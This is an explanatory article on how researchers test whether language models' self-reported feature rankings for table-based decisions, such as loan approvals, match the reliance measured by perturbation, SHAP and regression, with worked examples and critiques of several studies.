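# Self-reported feature rankings and measured feature reliance in language models that decide from tables

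## Stated rankings, measured reliance and rank correlation

A language model can make decisions about the rows of a table. Suppose a lender writes one loan application into the prompt as five named columns: income £31,000, debt £18,500, age 42, job "warehouse supervisor", region "North East". The lender asks whether to approve the loan, and the model outputs "refuse". The lender then asks which columns mattered most, and the model ranks them as income, debt, age, job, region. Nobody can tell from reading this list whether it matches what produced the refusal, even though it looks sensible and a loan officer might well have written the same one.

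A *tabular decision* is a prediction or choice that a model makes from a row of named columns in the prompt. Each column is a *feature* (researchers who study choices tend to write "attribute"), and the model's ordered list of features is its *self-reported ranking*. To check this ranking, a researcher needs a second one that doesn't come from the model's description of itself. Researchers usually get it by changing the application and observing the output, in four steps.

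1. Elicit the self-reported ranking. The researcher asks the model to order the features by importance, to score each one, or to name only the top few.
2. Perturb each feature. Taking one column at a time, the researcher removes it, masks it or replaces its value, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again.
3. Rank the features by effect. The size of the change in the model's output or accuracy is the feature's *measured reliance*, and the feature with the largest change goes first.
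4. Measure how far the two orders agree, usually with a *rank correlation*, a number that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, applied this procedure to nine models and 15 tables, three of them about lending. They gave each model a professional role, such as bank credit risk analyst for a set of German credit records, collected its predictions for a batch of rows and asked it to rank the features. They also deleted one column from every row and collected the predictions again.

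Deleting a value lets the model infer it from the other columns, such as income from job title. Replacing it, for example with another applicant's income, keeps the record complete but can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The two methods can give different results for the same column, so a reliance figure is of little use unless readers know which perturbation produced it.

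The rest of the prompt has to stay fixed too. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a model given a different instruction is in effect a different model. ChatGPT classified their film reviews with 92% accuracy when they asked only for a verdict. Accuracy was 88% when they also asked for an importance score for every word after the verdict, and 85% when the scores had to come first. These gaps amount to only a handful of reviews in a sample of 100 sentences, but a researcher who measures reliance with a prompt that asks only for a verdict and collects the ranking with a longer one may still be comparing two different systems.

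### Three questions that prompts confuse

"Which features are most important?" is a poor question to put to a model, because it has at least three readings:

- Which columns predict the outcome in the world? For a lender, these are the facts about applicants that go with default.
- Which columns does this model use in general, across many applications?
- Which columns drove this one decision?

A feature's rank can differ a lot depending on whether the ranking covers what predicts the outcome, what the model uses in general, or what affected one decision. Suppose the largest employer in one region closed and defaults there rose. Region now predicts default in the lender's records, but the model may output the same decisions whatever region is on the application. Region would then rank near the top of the predictors of default but at the bottom of the features the model uses. Similarly, income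 could affect the output more than any other column over a thousand applications, yet make no difference to one applicant's refusal because they owe so much that no income would have changed "refuse" to "approve".

Which features predict default and which features the model uses in general are separate questions that need different tests. An analyst can answer the first from the lender's records without running the language model. To answer the second, a researcher perturbs a column in many rows and pools the results. Li and colleagues score the self-reported ranking separately on each question. One score counts how many features from a ground-truth set appear near the top of the ranking, and the other compares the ranking with the effects of deleting each column. A model can name the right predictors and still decide on other grounds, since ordinary writing about credit in its training text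 could be enough to produce the list.

It is hard to rank columns by their influence on a single decision. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, perturbing a column in one application either flips the decision or leaves it alone. Five columns then yield five yes-or-no results, with many ties. To rank the columns, the researcher needs a finer output, such as a probability of refusal, or many random draws from the model on each version of the prompt. The researcher should not check the model's answer to "why did you refuse this applicant?" against an average over a thousand other applicants, because the two could differ only because one concerns a single applicant and the other concerns many.

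### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for judging such lists come from research on explaining language software in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. The lender's list is plausible, but its faithfulness is unknown.

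Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but wrong. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A loan officer who must explain a refusal to an applicant is in much the same position.

Their rules for testing faithfulness exclude human ratings of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a test should work just as well on the model's mistakes. The four-step comparison meets the first rule, since nobody grades the list. It meets the second only if the researcher measures the effect of a perturbation without using correct answers, and one common measure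 uses them.

Deleting columns to test a ranking is a form of erasure. Jacovi and Goldberg state, but do not endorse, its underlying assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Loan tables can easily violate the independence assumption. If an application gives both annual salary and monthly pay, deleting either one can leave the decision unchanged because the other carries the same information, while deleting both might flip it. One-at-a-time deletion would therefore put both columns at the bottom of the measured ranking, below a trivial column with no duplicate. Li and colleagues note that a researcher can delete a predefined group of columns together, though someone has to choose the groups.

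Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and for which inputs. For example, a ranking might be accurate for applicants with moderate debts but misleading for applicants with none. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view, and requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. A rank correlation meets this requirement because it can be zero or negative. But it tests only inputs and outputs, while the definition of faithfulness concerns the process between them.

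### The formulas

The *flip rate* is the simplest measure of reliance. For feature j and N applications:

flip rate(j) = (number of decisions that change when j is perturbed) / N

If deleting the debt feature changes 300 decisions out of 1,000, debt has a flip rate of 0.30. Researchers can calculate this without knowing who later repaid. The flip rate does not capture the direction of a change or any shift in probability that leaves the decision the same. For example, an application whose probability of refusal falls from 95% to 55% counts the same as one whose probability does not change.

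The *leave-one-out score* works through accuracy:

leave-one-out score(j) = accuracy with all columns − accuracy with column j removed from every row

If accuracy drops from 0.74 to 0.69 without the debt column, debt scores 0.05, the size of the drop. Li and colleagues call their version of this measure Leave-Any-Out (LAO). They rank features by the size of the drop, taking a larger one as a sign of stronger reliance.

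Flip rates and leave-one-out scores can disagree badly, and a little algebra shows why. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, every flip either turns a right answer wrong or turns a wrong answer right. Write L for the number of right answers lost and G for the number gained:

flip rate = (L + G) / N

leave-one-out score = (L − G) / N

Suppose debt's 300 flips consist of 150 losses and 150 gains. The flip rate is still 0.30, but the leave-one-out score is zero. With 100 losses and 200 gains, the score is −0.10, and debt falls towards the bottom of the ranking even though deleting it changed nearly a third of the decisions. The leave-one-out score measures how much a column helps the model, not how much the model uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to correct answers applies here, because a column that regularly misleads the model looks like one the model ignores. Li and colleagues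 were studying whether models understand a domain, so an accuracy-based score is a natural choice for them.

The score also doesn't show why accuracy fell. Li and colleagues ask the model for a whole sequence of labels in one output and match predictions to true labels in order, up to the length of the shorter list. If a deletion caused the model to skip a row, the later labels would be misaligned, and accuracy could drop for a reason unrelated to credit. They track output length separately, which helps to catch this.

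For the agreement between two rankings of m features, *Spearman's rho* starts from d, the difference between a feature's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

The squaring makes one large displacement cost more than several small ones with the same total. *Kendall's tau* works on pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they put different features ahead. With C concordant and D discordant pairs:

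τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Both formulas in this form assume that neither ranking contains ties. *Top-k overlap* is cruder and easier to explain to a loan officer:

top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

### A worked example with five columns

In the lender example, the model's self-reported ranking is income, debt, age, job, then region. The researcher deletes each column in turn from 1,000 applications and counts how many decisions change.

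| Feature | Self-reported rank | Flip rate | Measured rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Debt | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 0.02 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Job | 4 | 0.12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Region | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5. The five features make ten pairs. The two rankings order three pairs differently (income and debt, income and job, age and job) and the other seven the same way, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The self-reported top two are income and debt, and the measured top two are debt and job, so the top-2 overlap is 1/2.

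Rho and tau have different values here even though both are computed from the same pair of lists. Their scales differ, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau from another.

Both correlations ignore the size of the effects. Debt's flip rate could be 0.13 or 0.90 without changing the results. But small differences can matter a lot if they alter the order. If deleting income had flipped 130 of the thousand decisions instead of 100, income would have ranked above job. Rho would then be 0.8, tau 0.6 and the top-2 overlap 1. Noise of that size in the measurements could therefore turn a middling result into a good one.

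Swapping two neighbouring features lowers both correlations by the same amount wherever the swap occurs in the list. If a self-reported ranking matches the measured one except that the top two features, debt and job, are swapped, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8. Both values are the same if only the bottom two, age and region, are swapped. These are very different errors for the lender, because debt flips 180 more decisions than job does, while age flips ten more than region.

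Top-k overlap considers only which features are in the top k, ignoring their order and everything ranked below them. It also depends heavily on k. In the worked example, it is 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2, 2/3 for k = 3 and 1 for k = 4. A researcher who picks k after seeing the data can therefore make the agreement look weak or strong.

None of these measures of agreement captures the direction of a feature's effect. A model that favours older applicants and a model that favours younger ones can have the same flip rates for age, the same self-reported rankings and therefore the same correlations.

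### Human judges, then film reviews

Psychologists made the same comparison with people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) summarises a 1971 review of that work by Slovic and Lichtenstein. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists, who made diagnoses from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers, who assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential. Each judge stated how much weight they had given each indicator, and the researchers compared those weights with the ones in a regression fitted to the judge's decisions. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all of the studies also found some agreement. They attributed it to training, because a stockbroker has learned which indicators ought to count and can recite them without observing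 any thought process. They also report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants read a job application, rated the applicant and reported how each of five facts had influenced them. The experimenters had varied these facts, which included her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Observers who never saw the application, and only guessed how such facts would influence them, were about as accurate on every rating and reached 0.98 on intelligence. Each correlation is calculated from only five effects. Critics later reanalysed the experiment and found evidence that participants did have access to their own reasons, and the question is still disputed.

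Nisbett and Wilson's practical advice still holds despite that dispute, and it applies to language models with almost no change. They wanted researchers to use "causal theory controls" before crediting judges with insight. These controls test how well the judges' weights can be predicted from what they would have said beforehand, or from what they believe an average colleague does. For the lender, that means asking the model for a ranking before it has any applications in its prompt, and asking a different model what a lender would weigh. If the second model's ranking also reaches a rho of 0.5, the original model's 0.5 is no evidence that its self-report draws on anything beyond common knowledge about lending. A high correlation needs this control as much as a low one does, and arguably more, because people are less inclined to question it.

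Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a language model, using words instead of table columns. ChatGPT gave a verdict on each film review, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an importance score for every word. The researchers compared these self-reported scores with those from two standard methods. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and scores it by how far the model's confidence falls. LIME deletes random subsets of words and fits a linear regression to the results, which took an average of 183 perturbations and about 20 minutes per explanation. They then tested all three sets of scores by deleting or keeping the words each had ranked highest, and no method was clearly better. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before the word scores, the self-reported scores got 0.27 on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the top-ranked words are deleted. LIME also got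 0.27, and occlusion got 0.20. By these tests, ChatGPT's own scores were about as good as LIME's and didn't require repeated perturbations. However, the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

Part of the trouble was that deleting a word often did not change ChatGPT's numerical output. This happened for 54.5% of words when the verdict came first and 82.6% when the importance scores came first. The self-reported scores were also coarse, with an average of fewer than six distinct values for a sentence of about 18 words. An occlusion ranking in which most words tie at zero is a weak standard for judging other explanations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have been unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and that all three methods may have been mediocre. Tables avoid some of the problems of deleting words from a single review. Li and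 colleagues argue that columns have names and fixed meanings shared by every row, so a researcher can delete debt from a thousand applications and add up the effects.

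## Shapley values for loan, bankruptcy and licence predictions

Deleting one column at a time underrates columns that carry the same information, such as annual salary and monthly pay. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by also checking what a feature adds when other features are missing. It is the feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added.

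### A two-feature example

Suppose the lender's model outputs a probability of refusal, and the application has only two columns.

| Columns the model sees | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.40 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.50. If debt comes first, it adds 0.30 and income then adds 0.40. Income's Shapley value is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. Debt's is the average of 0.50 and 0.30, which is 0.40. The two values add up to 0.70, the gap between the empty application and the full one. Deleting one column at a time would give 0.40 for income and 0.50 for debt. These add up to 0.90 because each deletion also removes the extra effect of having both columns, so the total counts that effect twice.

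If the two columns are instead salary and monthly pay, the probability is 0.20 with neither and 0.60 with either or both. Deleting one column from the full application has no effect, so both score zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever column comes first adds 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.20.

For m features, write v(S) for the output when the model sees only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature j is:

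φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^m sets of features. With 21 columns, that is more than two million prompts for one applicant, so the SHAP software estimates the values from a sample.

### The cost of explaining one applicant

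Two papers from the same group applied SHAP to language models that predict from financial tables. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025) tested three models on records from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025) tested four models on loans, company bankruptcies and the expiry of professional licences.

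In both papers, the model gives a probability, such as that of a borrower repaying in full, because a yes-or-no label would hide most of the effect of changing a column. The model writes this probability as text, so it can still be coarse. In the October paper, Qwen-2.5-7B's output hardly changed with any feature. The most influential one, the loan's grade, had an average effect of 0.025, and the loan's length had an effect that rounded to 0.000.

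SHAP makes a feature "missing" by replacing its value with values from a background sample rather than deleting it. The researchers grouped the records into five clusters and used the cluster centres as the background, so every masked version of an application goes to the model five times and the software averages the results. Like other replacement methods, this can create inconsistent records. The amount, interest rate and length of a loan determine its monthly instalment, so replacing one of the four produces a loan whose figures don't add up, and the measured effect includes the model's response to that inconsistency.

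The software then samples a few random orders, or permutations, and adds the features one by one in each. For the 21 loan features, the papers calculate the cost per applicant as follows:

4 permutations × 22 versions of the application × 5 background centres = 440 model calls

At 440 calls per applicant, 250 applicants require about 110,000 calls for one model on one dataset, and the whole December study requires 1.32 million. SHAP's better-known kernel method would have needed about 2,205 calls per applicant. The figure of 440 may be too low, because the papers' rule for setting the number of permutations allows for about 42 versions of the application in each permutation, which would bring the figure to 840. Four orders are a tiny sample of the possible orders, so the values for any one applicant are noisy, although averages over 250 applicants should be steadier. The researchers acknowledge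 that a different background or more permutations could change the values, but they did not test this.

### Directions reported without a row

The December study covers four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The bankruptcy data describe 7,027 Polish companies, of which 271 went bankrupt within a year. The loan data contain 79,206 applications, about 80% of them repaid. The licence data cover 23,001 employees in Hong Kong's securities industry, 478 of whom did not have their licence renewed the following month.

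AlMarri and colleagues asked the models for the direction of each feature's impact, one feature at a time, rather than for a ranking. The prompt described the task, named the positive class (bankruptcy, for example) and a single feature, and asked whether that feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. It included no application or prediction. A second version also asked for a brief rationale.

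To find the direction of a feature's effect on each model's predictions, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the feature's SHAP values and its actual values across the 250 rows. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. They classed a feature as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between. For example, if larger debts tend to have SHAP values that lower the predicted probability of repayment, the correlation is negative, and the self-report is correct if the model answered "negative".

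Under this rule, a column that barely affects the output counts as strongly negative if its tiny effects fall steadily as its value rises. A column with large effects can count as neutral if those effects first rise and then fall. With 250 rows, if the true correlation is zero, the measured one would fall outside the cut-offs about one time in nine. Extreme values can also dominate a Pearson correlation, and the bankruptcy data has many of them. Even without the top and bottom 1% of companies, the ratio of operating profit to financial expenses ranges from about −12 to over 4,100.

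The table gives the number of features on which the self-report matched the measured direction when the prompt asked for a rationale.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12) | Licences (15) | All 47 | Average of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 13 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 29.4% |

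The researchers put chance at 33% because there are three possible answers. That is right only if the self-reports or the measured directions divide evenly among the three. Suppose a model answers "positive" for 80% of features and splits the rest equally between the other two answers. If the measured directions are 50% positive, 10% neutral and 40% negative, answers unrelated to them would match 45% of the time. If the measured directions are 20% positive, 10% neutral and 70% negative, such answers would match 24% of the time. Qwen's 29.4% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing, and some of Gemma's 57.2% could come from favourable proportions. The researchers recommend measures such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for this, but report only percentages.

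The small number of features also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for Gemma's 8 out of 12 on loans is about 39% to 86%. Over all 47 features, the interval is roughly 43% to 71% for Gemma and 19% to 44% for Qwen, so Gemma probably did better than one in three and Qwen may have been guessing. Even these intervals assume the features are independent, although many of the bankruptcy ratios share a denominator.

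Asking for a rationale raised the average for every model, and the paper describes the benefit as moderate but consistent. However, total matches rose only from 69 to 78 out of 188, and the number fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and task. Llama matched 21 features with or without a rationale.

A bigger problem is that the question was about a feature's impact "on the classification task", not on the model's own predictions. A sensible answer would describe what predicts bankruptcy in the world rather than what the model uses. These can easily differ here because the models predicted poorly. On Hong Kong licences, Llama and Qwen had AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.43. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

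"Positive" is ambiguous too. The positive class in the bankruptcy task is going bankrupt, but "positive" for a profit ratio could mean that profit is good for the company. The paper's two illustrations are compatible with this reading. Qwen and Mistral each labelled their most influential bankruptcy feature positive, yet higher values of it lowered their predicted probability of bankruptcy, as expected of a sign of financial health. Asking whether a higher value raises or lowers the probability of bankruptcy would have removed the ambiguity.

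The October paper's example is easier to interpret because its positive outcome is a repaid loan. All three models reported that a higher debt-to-income ratio has a negative effect, as most lenders would. For Gemma-2-9B, though, the SHAP values turned positive at high ratios, meaning that a very high debt burden raised its predicted probability of repayment. A single word can't describe an effect that changes direction, and the self-report was wrong for the most indebted applicants, where a lender would most want it to be right. The self-reports and SHAP values agreed for all three models on the loan's sub-grade, a finer version of its grade.

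### Do feature names explain the mismatch?

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that "lexical priors" shape the self-reports. By this they mean the associations that words such as "profit" and "liabilities" carry from the model's training text. They contrast these associations with the relationships specific to the dataset, which they think the SHAP values capture.

The claim about self-reports is true almost by construction, because the prompt contained only a feature name and a task description. The claim about SHAP values is harder to accept, because the models made their predictions without any labelled examples and so could not learn how debt relates to repayment among these borrowers. Their SHAP values show how the output changes with the numbers in the row, but the models learned those responses in training too. The mismatch is therefore between two uses of the same background knowledge,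 one with a single feature name and one with a full row of names and values.

*Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares numerical predictions made with correct and anonymised feature names. With five examples, adding the feature names raised R², the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, by 0.20 when the prompt named the target and by 0.24 when it did not. Rescaling the values while keeping the correct names lowered R² by 0.11, which suggests that models combine the names with some knowledge of normal values.

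AlMarri and colleagues propose replacing the feature names with neutral labels such as f1 and f2 to reduce the bias. Doing this in the self-report prompt would show very little, since a model has no basis for judging "f7" without seeing any data. It would be more informative to anonymise the names in the prediction prompt and recalculate the SHAP values. If many directions reversed or disappeared, the names had been shaping the decisions as well as the reports. If the directions stayed the same, the model had been responding to the numbers rather than the names. Swapping names would be a sharper test. If the researcher labelled the income column "debt", and larger incomes then lowered the predicted probability of repayment, the name would be controlling the direction.

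Researchers could test self-reports more fairly by showing the model anonymised rows with its own predictions, then asking whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. Agreement above chance could not come from ordinary knowledge about credit. It still would not show that the model has special access to its own workings, because another model could infer the same trends from the same rows.

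The choice of comparison matters in all of these tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examines TabLLM, an earlier system that converts table rows to text for a language model. TabLLM's published values-only version removed both the feature names and the template around the values, so either change could have caused any difference in performance. The new test replaces only the names, with identifiers such as "feature_001", and keeps the template, order and formatting. On a set of German credit records, prompts with the original names scored 0.09 higher in AUROC than prompts with replaced names but 0.13 lower than the published values-only version, so names appear to help in one comparison and hurt in the other.

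*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) also labels the outcomes "Class 0" and "Class 1" instead of no and yes. To rely less on old, widely used tables, it adds newer datasets, including two from July 2025 that were released after the newest model tested. This is a sensible precaution for loan data that have been public for years. Even so, anonymisation is rarely complete. For example, a column that contains only "36 months" and "60 months" still looks like the length of a loan.

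### Measuring the whole output distribution

In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) changed both the perturbation and the measurement. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model to predict income from census records and heart disease from clinical measurements. Each row appears in the prompt as a string of fields such as "age:50 workclass:private". TabSHAP removes a feature by deleting the whole field, both name and value, without replacing it. Deleting individual tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) could turn an age of 50 into 5 or leave a field name with no value.

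TabSHAP does not ask the model to write a probability. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens and adds together the variants of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". It then compares the distribution for the full row, P, with the distribution for the reduced row, Q. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

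JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Dividing the divergence by ln 2 gives a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. If the probability of refusal falls from 95% to 55%, the flip rate is unaffected, but the scaled divergence is 0.17.

A feature's score is the average similarity to the full output across sampled sets of features that include it, minus the average across sets that leave it out. This approximates a Shapley value without using the exact weights. With 13 or 14 features, the sampling reaches its cap of 800 sets per row, so the method takes no less computation than the one in the loan studies. The score also doesn't show the direction of the effect, because a divergence is the same size whether refusal becomes more or less likely. Researchers could therefore use TabSHAP to check a self-reported ranking, but not a claim that debt counts against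 an applicant.

Chaudhary and colleagues checked the rankings with a deletion test. They removed the fields from each row one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how the probability of the original prediction fell. If a ranking is good, the probability should fall early. They compared TabSHAP's order with a random order and with the order from XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a predictor out of many small decision trees. They report that the probability fell more sharply with TabSHAP's order than with the other two on both datasets.

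TabSHAP's win over random order is not very surprising, because its ranking and the test both rely on omitting fields from the same model's prompt. The comparison with XGBoost is more useful. On the census data, the two overall rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65, which many people would call good agreement, but XGBoost's order was a worse guide than TabSHAP's to which fields affected the language model's predictions. The language model gave more weight to descriptive columns such as occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to numerical ones such as hours worked per week.

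The study did not ask the model which features mattered. A follow-up could easily add the model's self-reported ranking as a fourth deletion order, which would test the self-report directly, much as Huang and colleagues did with words in film reviews. The results come from one fine-tuned model and two small tables, and proofs about attribution methods limit what even exact Shapley values can establish.

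### When the reference is a different model

Calculating SHAP values for XGBoost takes far less compute than making hundreds of calls to a language model for each row, so some researchers compare a language model's list of important features with the importances from a tree-based model trained on the same table. This comparison does not test whether the language model itself relies on the features it lists.

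In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only a task description and feature names, and asked them to score each feature's importance from 0 to 1. They then trained an ordinary statistical model on the highest-scoring features. GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of established methods such as the LASSO, a regression that uses the training data to drop unhelpful features. This held across 14 small datasets, some published after the models' training data ended, and on larger ones with around 3,000 features. The scores had a positive rank correlation with XGBoost's SHAP values, and the correlation generally rose with the size of the language model.

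In this experiment the language model never made a prediction about a row, so there were no decisions for its feature scores to explain. The scores still agreed with XGBoost. Nisbett and Wilson wanted this control for human judges, with a ranking collected before the judge has seen any cases. The scores come from the model's knowledge of what usually predicts heart failure or default, and the SHAP values come from data in which those same factors are predictive. Jeong and colleagues expect the method to struggle when feature names carry little meaning or when a dataset's patterns differ from the usual associations.

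In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) state that they are asking language models about another model's predictions. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash an applicant's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked which features had most likely contributed to that prediction.

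When the prompt included the correct ranking, the models copied it with one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name in which "Past 2 Years" became "Past 2 Months". Without the ranking, the average top-4 overlap ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 for the logistic regression and from 0.10 to 0.23 for XGBoost. Picking four features at random out of 24 would give 0.17. Two worked examples with correct answers raised GPT-4-turbo's overlap to 0.52 for the logistic regression and 0.38 for XGBoost.

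These scores are poor, but the language models were guessing about a system whose coefficients and trees they had never seen, so the scores are not evidence of unfaithful self-explanation. Geng and colleagues think the overlaps were higher for XGBoost, the stronger model, because its top features are closer to general rules of thumb about credit. If so, the overlap would measure shared knowledge. They also warn that even good alignment would not guarantee a faithful explanation.

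The distinction is easier to miss when the language model makes its own predictions. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions and to list its top five features each time. They compared each list with XGBoost's top five for the same patient. Their divergence score is 1 minus Kendall's tau, so it ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. A feature that appears in only one list is ranked sixth in the other.

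| What the prompt added | Divergence score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 49.0% |
| XGBoost's top five features | 0.88 | 52.0% |
| Four labelled examples | 1.40 | 68.3% |
| Both | 0.38 | 75.3% |

The starting score of 1.54 mostly reflects how few features the lists shared, usually one or two, rather than strong disagreement about the features' order. Under the scoring rule, two lists with no features in common get 1.56, or 1.71 with the usual correction for ties.

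At this stage, the model did not correctly identify a single kidney injury, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is what a model would get by answering "no injury" for every patient. If it did so, none of the features affected its answers, so a faithful list would have been empty and XGBoost's top five features were the wrong standard for comparison.

The score fell to 0.38 because the prompt now contained the list that the researchers were using as the reference. Dasula and colleagues call the result of supplying only that list "shallow adoption". Qwen's lists moved much closer to XGBoost's, but Qwen's accuracy rose by just three points. The labelled examples raised accuracy by 19 points but hardly changed the lists. The score and the predictions can therefore each improve without much change in the other. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's lists are self-reports and may not be faithful,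 and that supplying XGBoost's features could leak information about the answers.

Comparing two models' feature importances can still show whether they decide in similar ways. In their December study, AlMarri and colleagues compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, another tree-based program, and found average Kendall correlations of 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. A bank might reasonably worry about a credit model that differs so much from one trained on its own records, but this comparison doesn't involve self-reports.

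Checking a language model's self-report against a different model can penalise an accurate report. In the October loan data, LightGBM's predicted probability of repayment rose with the interest rate, while all three language models' predictions fell. A language model that reported a negative effect for interest rates would be right about its own predictions, but its report would count as wrong if compared with LightGBM.

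## Choices between two profiles: the named reason and the fitted driver

A regression fitted to the language model's own choices, like the ones psychologists fitted to stockbrokers' decisions, is a better reference than a different program trained on the same table. Freedman and Toni take this approach in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). They estimate from a set of choices how much weight a model gives each attribute, work out which attribute drove each new choice, and compare that attribute with the one the model named.

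### The two-option task

Each problem offers two options, A and B, described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. In the drugs theme, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other two themes use the same structure for public policies and software. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute. The prompt gives a goal, such as the best five-year patient outcome, that is too vague to have a single right answer, so the method doesn't need correct labels.

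The model answers in one line with an option and the single most important attribute for that choice, such as "A. Safety." Collecting both in one response avoids comparing answers to two different prompts. Each pair of options appears in four versions, which combine two attribute orders with two option orders. The researchers sampled three responses to each version. With 400 pairs for fitting the regression and 100 for testing it, this gives 4,800 training responses and 1,200 test responses for each model and theme.

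The models tested were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. For the two GPT-5 models, "thinking" meant low instead of minimal reasoning effort. For Ministral, it meant a separately trained version of the model, so the two conditions differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

### From choices to a driver

The regression starts with the difference between the options on each attribute. Low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1, so the difference d runs from −2 to 2 and is positive when A is better. If p is the probability of choosing A:

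log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ

Each coefficient βⱼ is the weight of attribute j across all the training choices, and β₀ measures any general preference for option A. In a single choice, attribute j contributes βⱼdⱼ, which favours A if positive and B if negative. The *driver* is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

Here is one pair with invented coefficients, and β₀ set to zero.

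| Attribute | Coefficient | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | medium | high | −1 | −1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | high | low | 2 | 1.8 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | medium | low | 1 | 0.5 |
| Durability | 0.4 | low | medium | −1 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, which gives drug A a probability of 67%. Efficacy has the largest coefficient, but safety is the driver because the drugs differ by two levels on safety and only one on efficacy. Efficacy counts against A, but even if A had been one level better on it, efficacy's contribution of 1.2 would have been smaller than safety's 1.8.

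An answer of "efficacy" for this choice would match the model's general priorities but not what drove this decision. Goldstein (1990), in *Judgments of relative importance in decision making*, drew a similar distinction for people, between global and local interpretations of an attribute's weight. Features are hard to rank from one yes-or-no decision, so the regression estimates their weights from many other choices, assuming that the model weighs attributes the same way every time.

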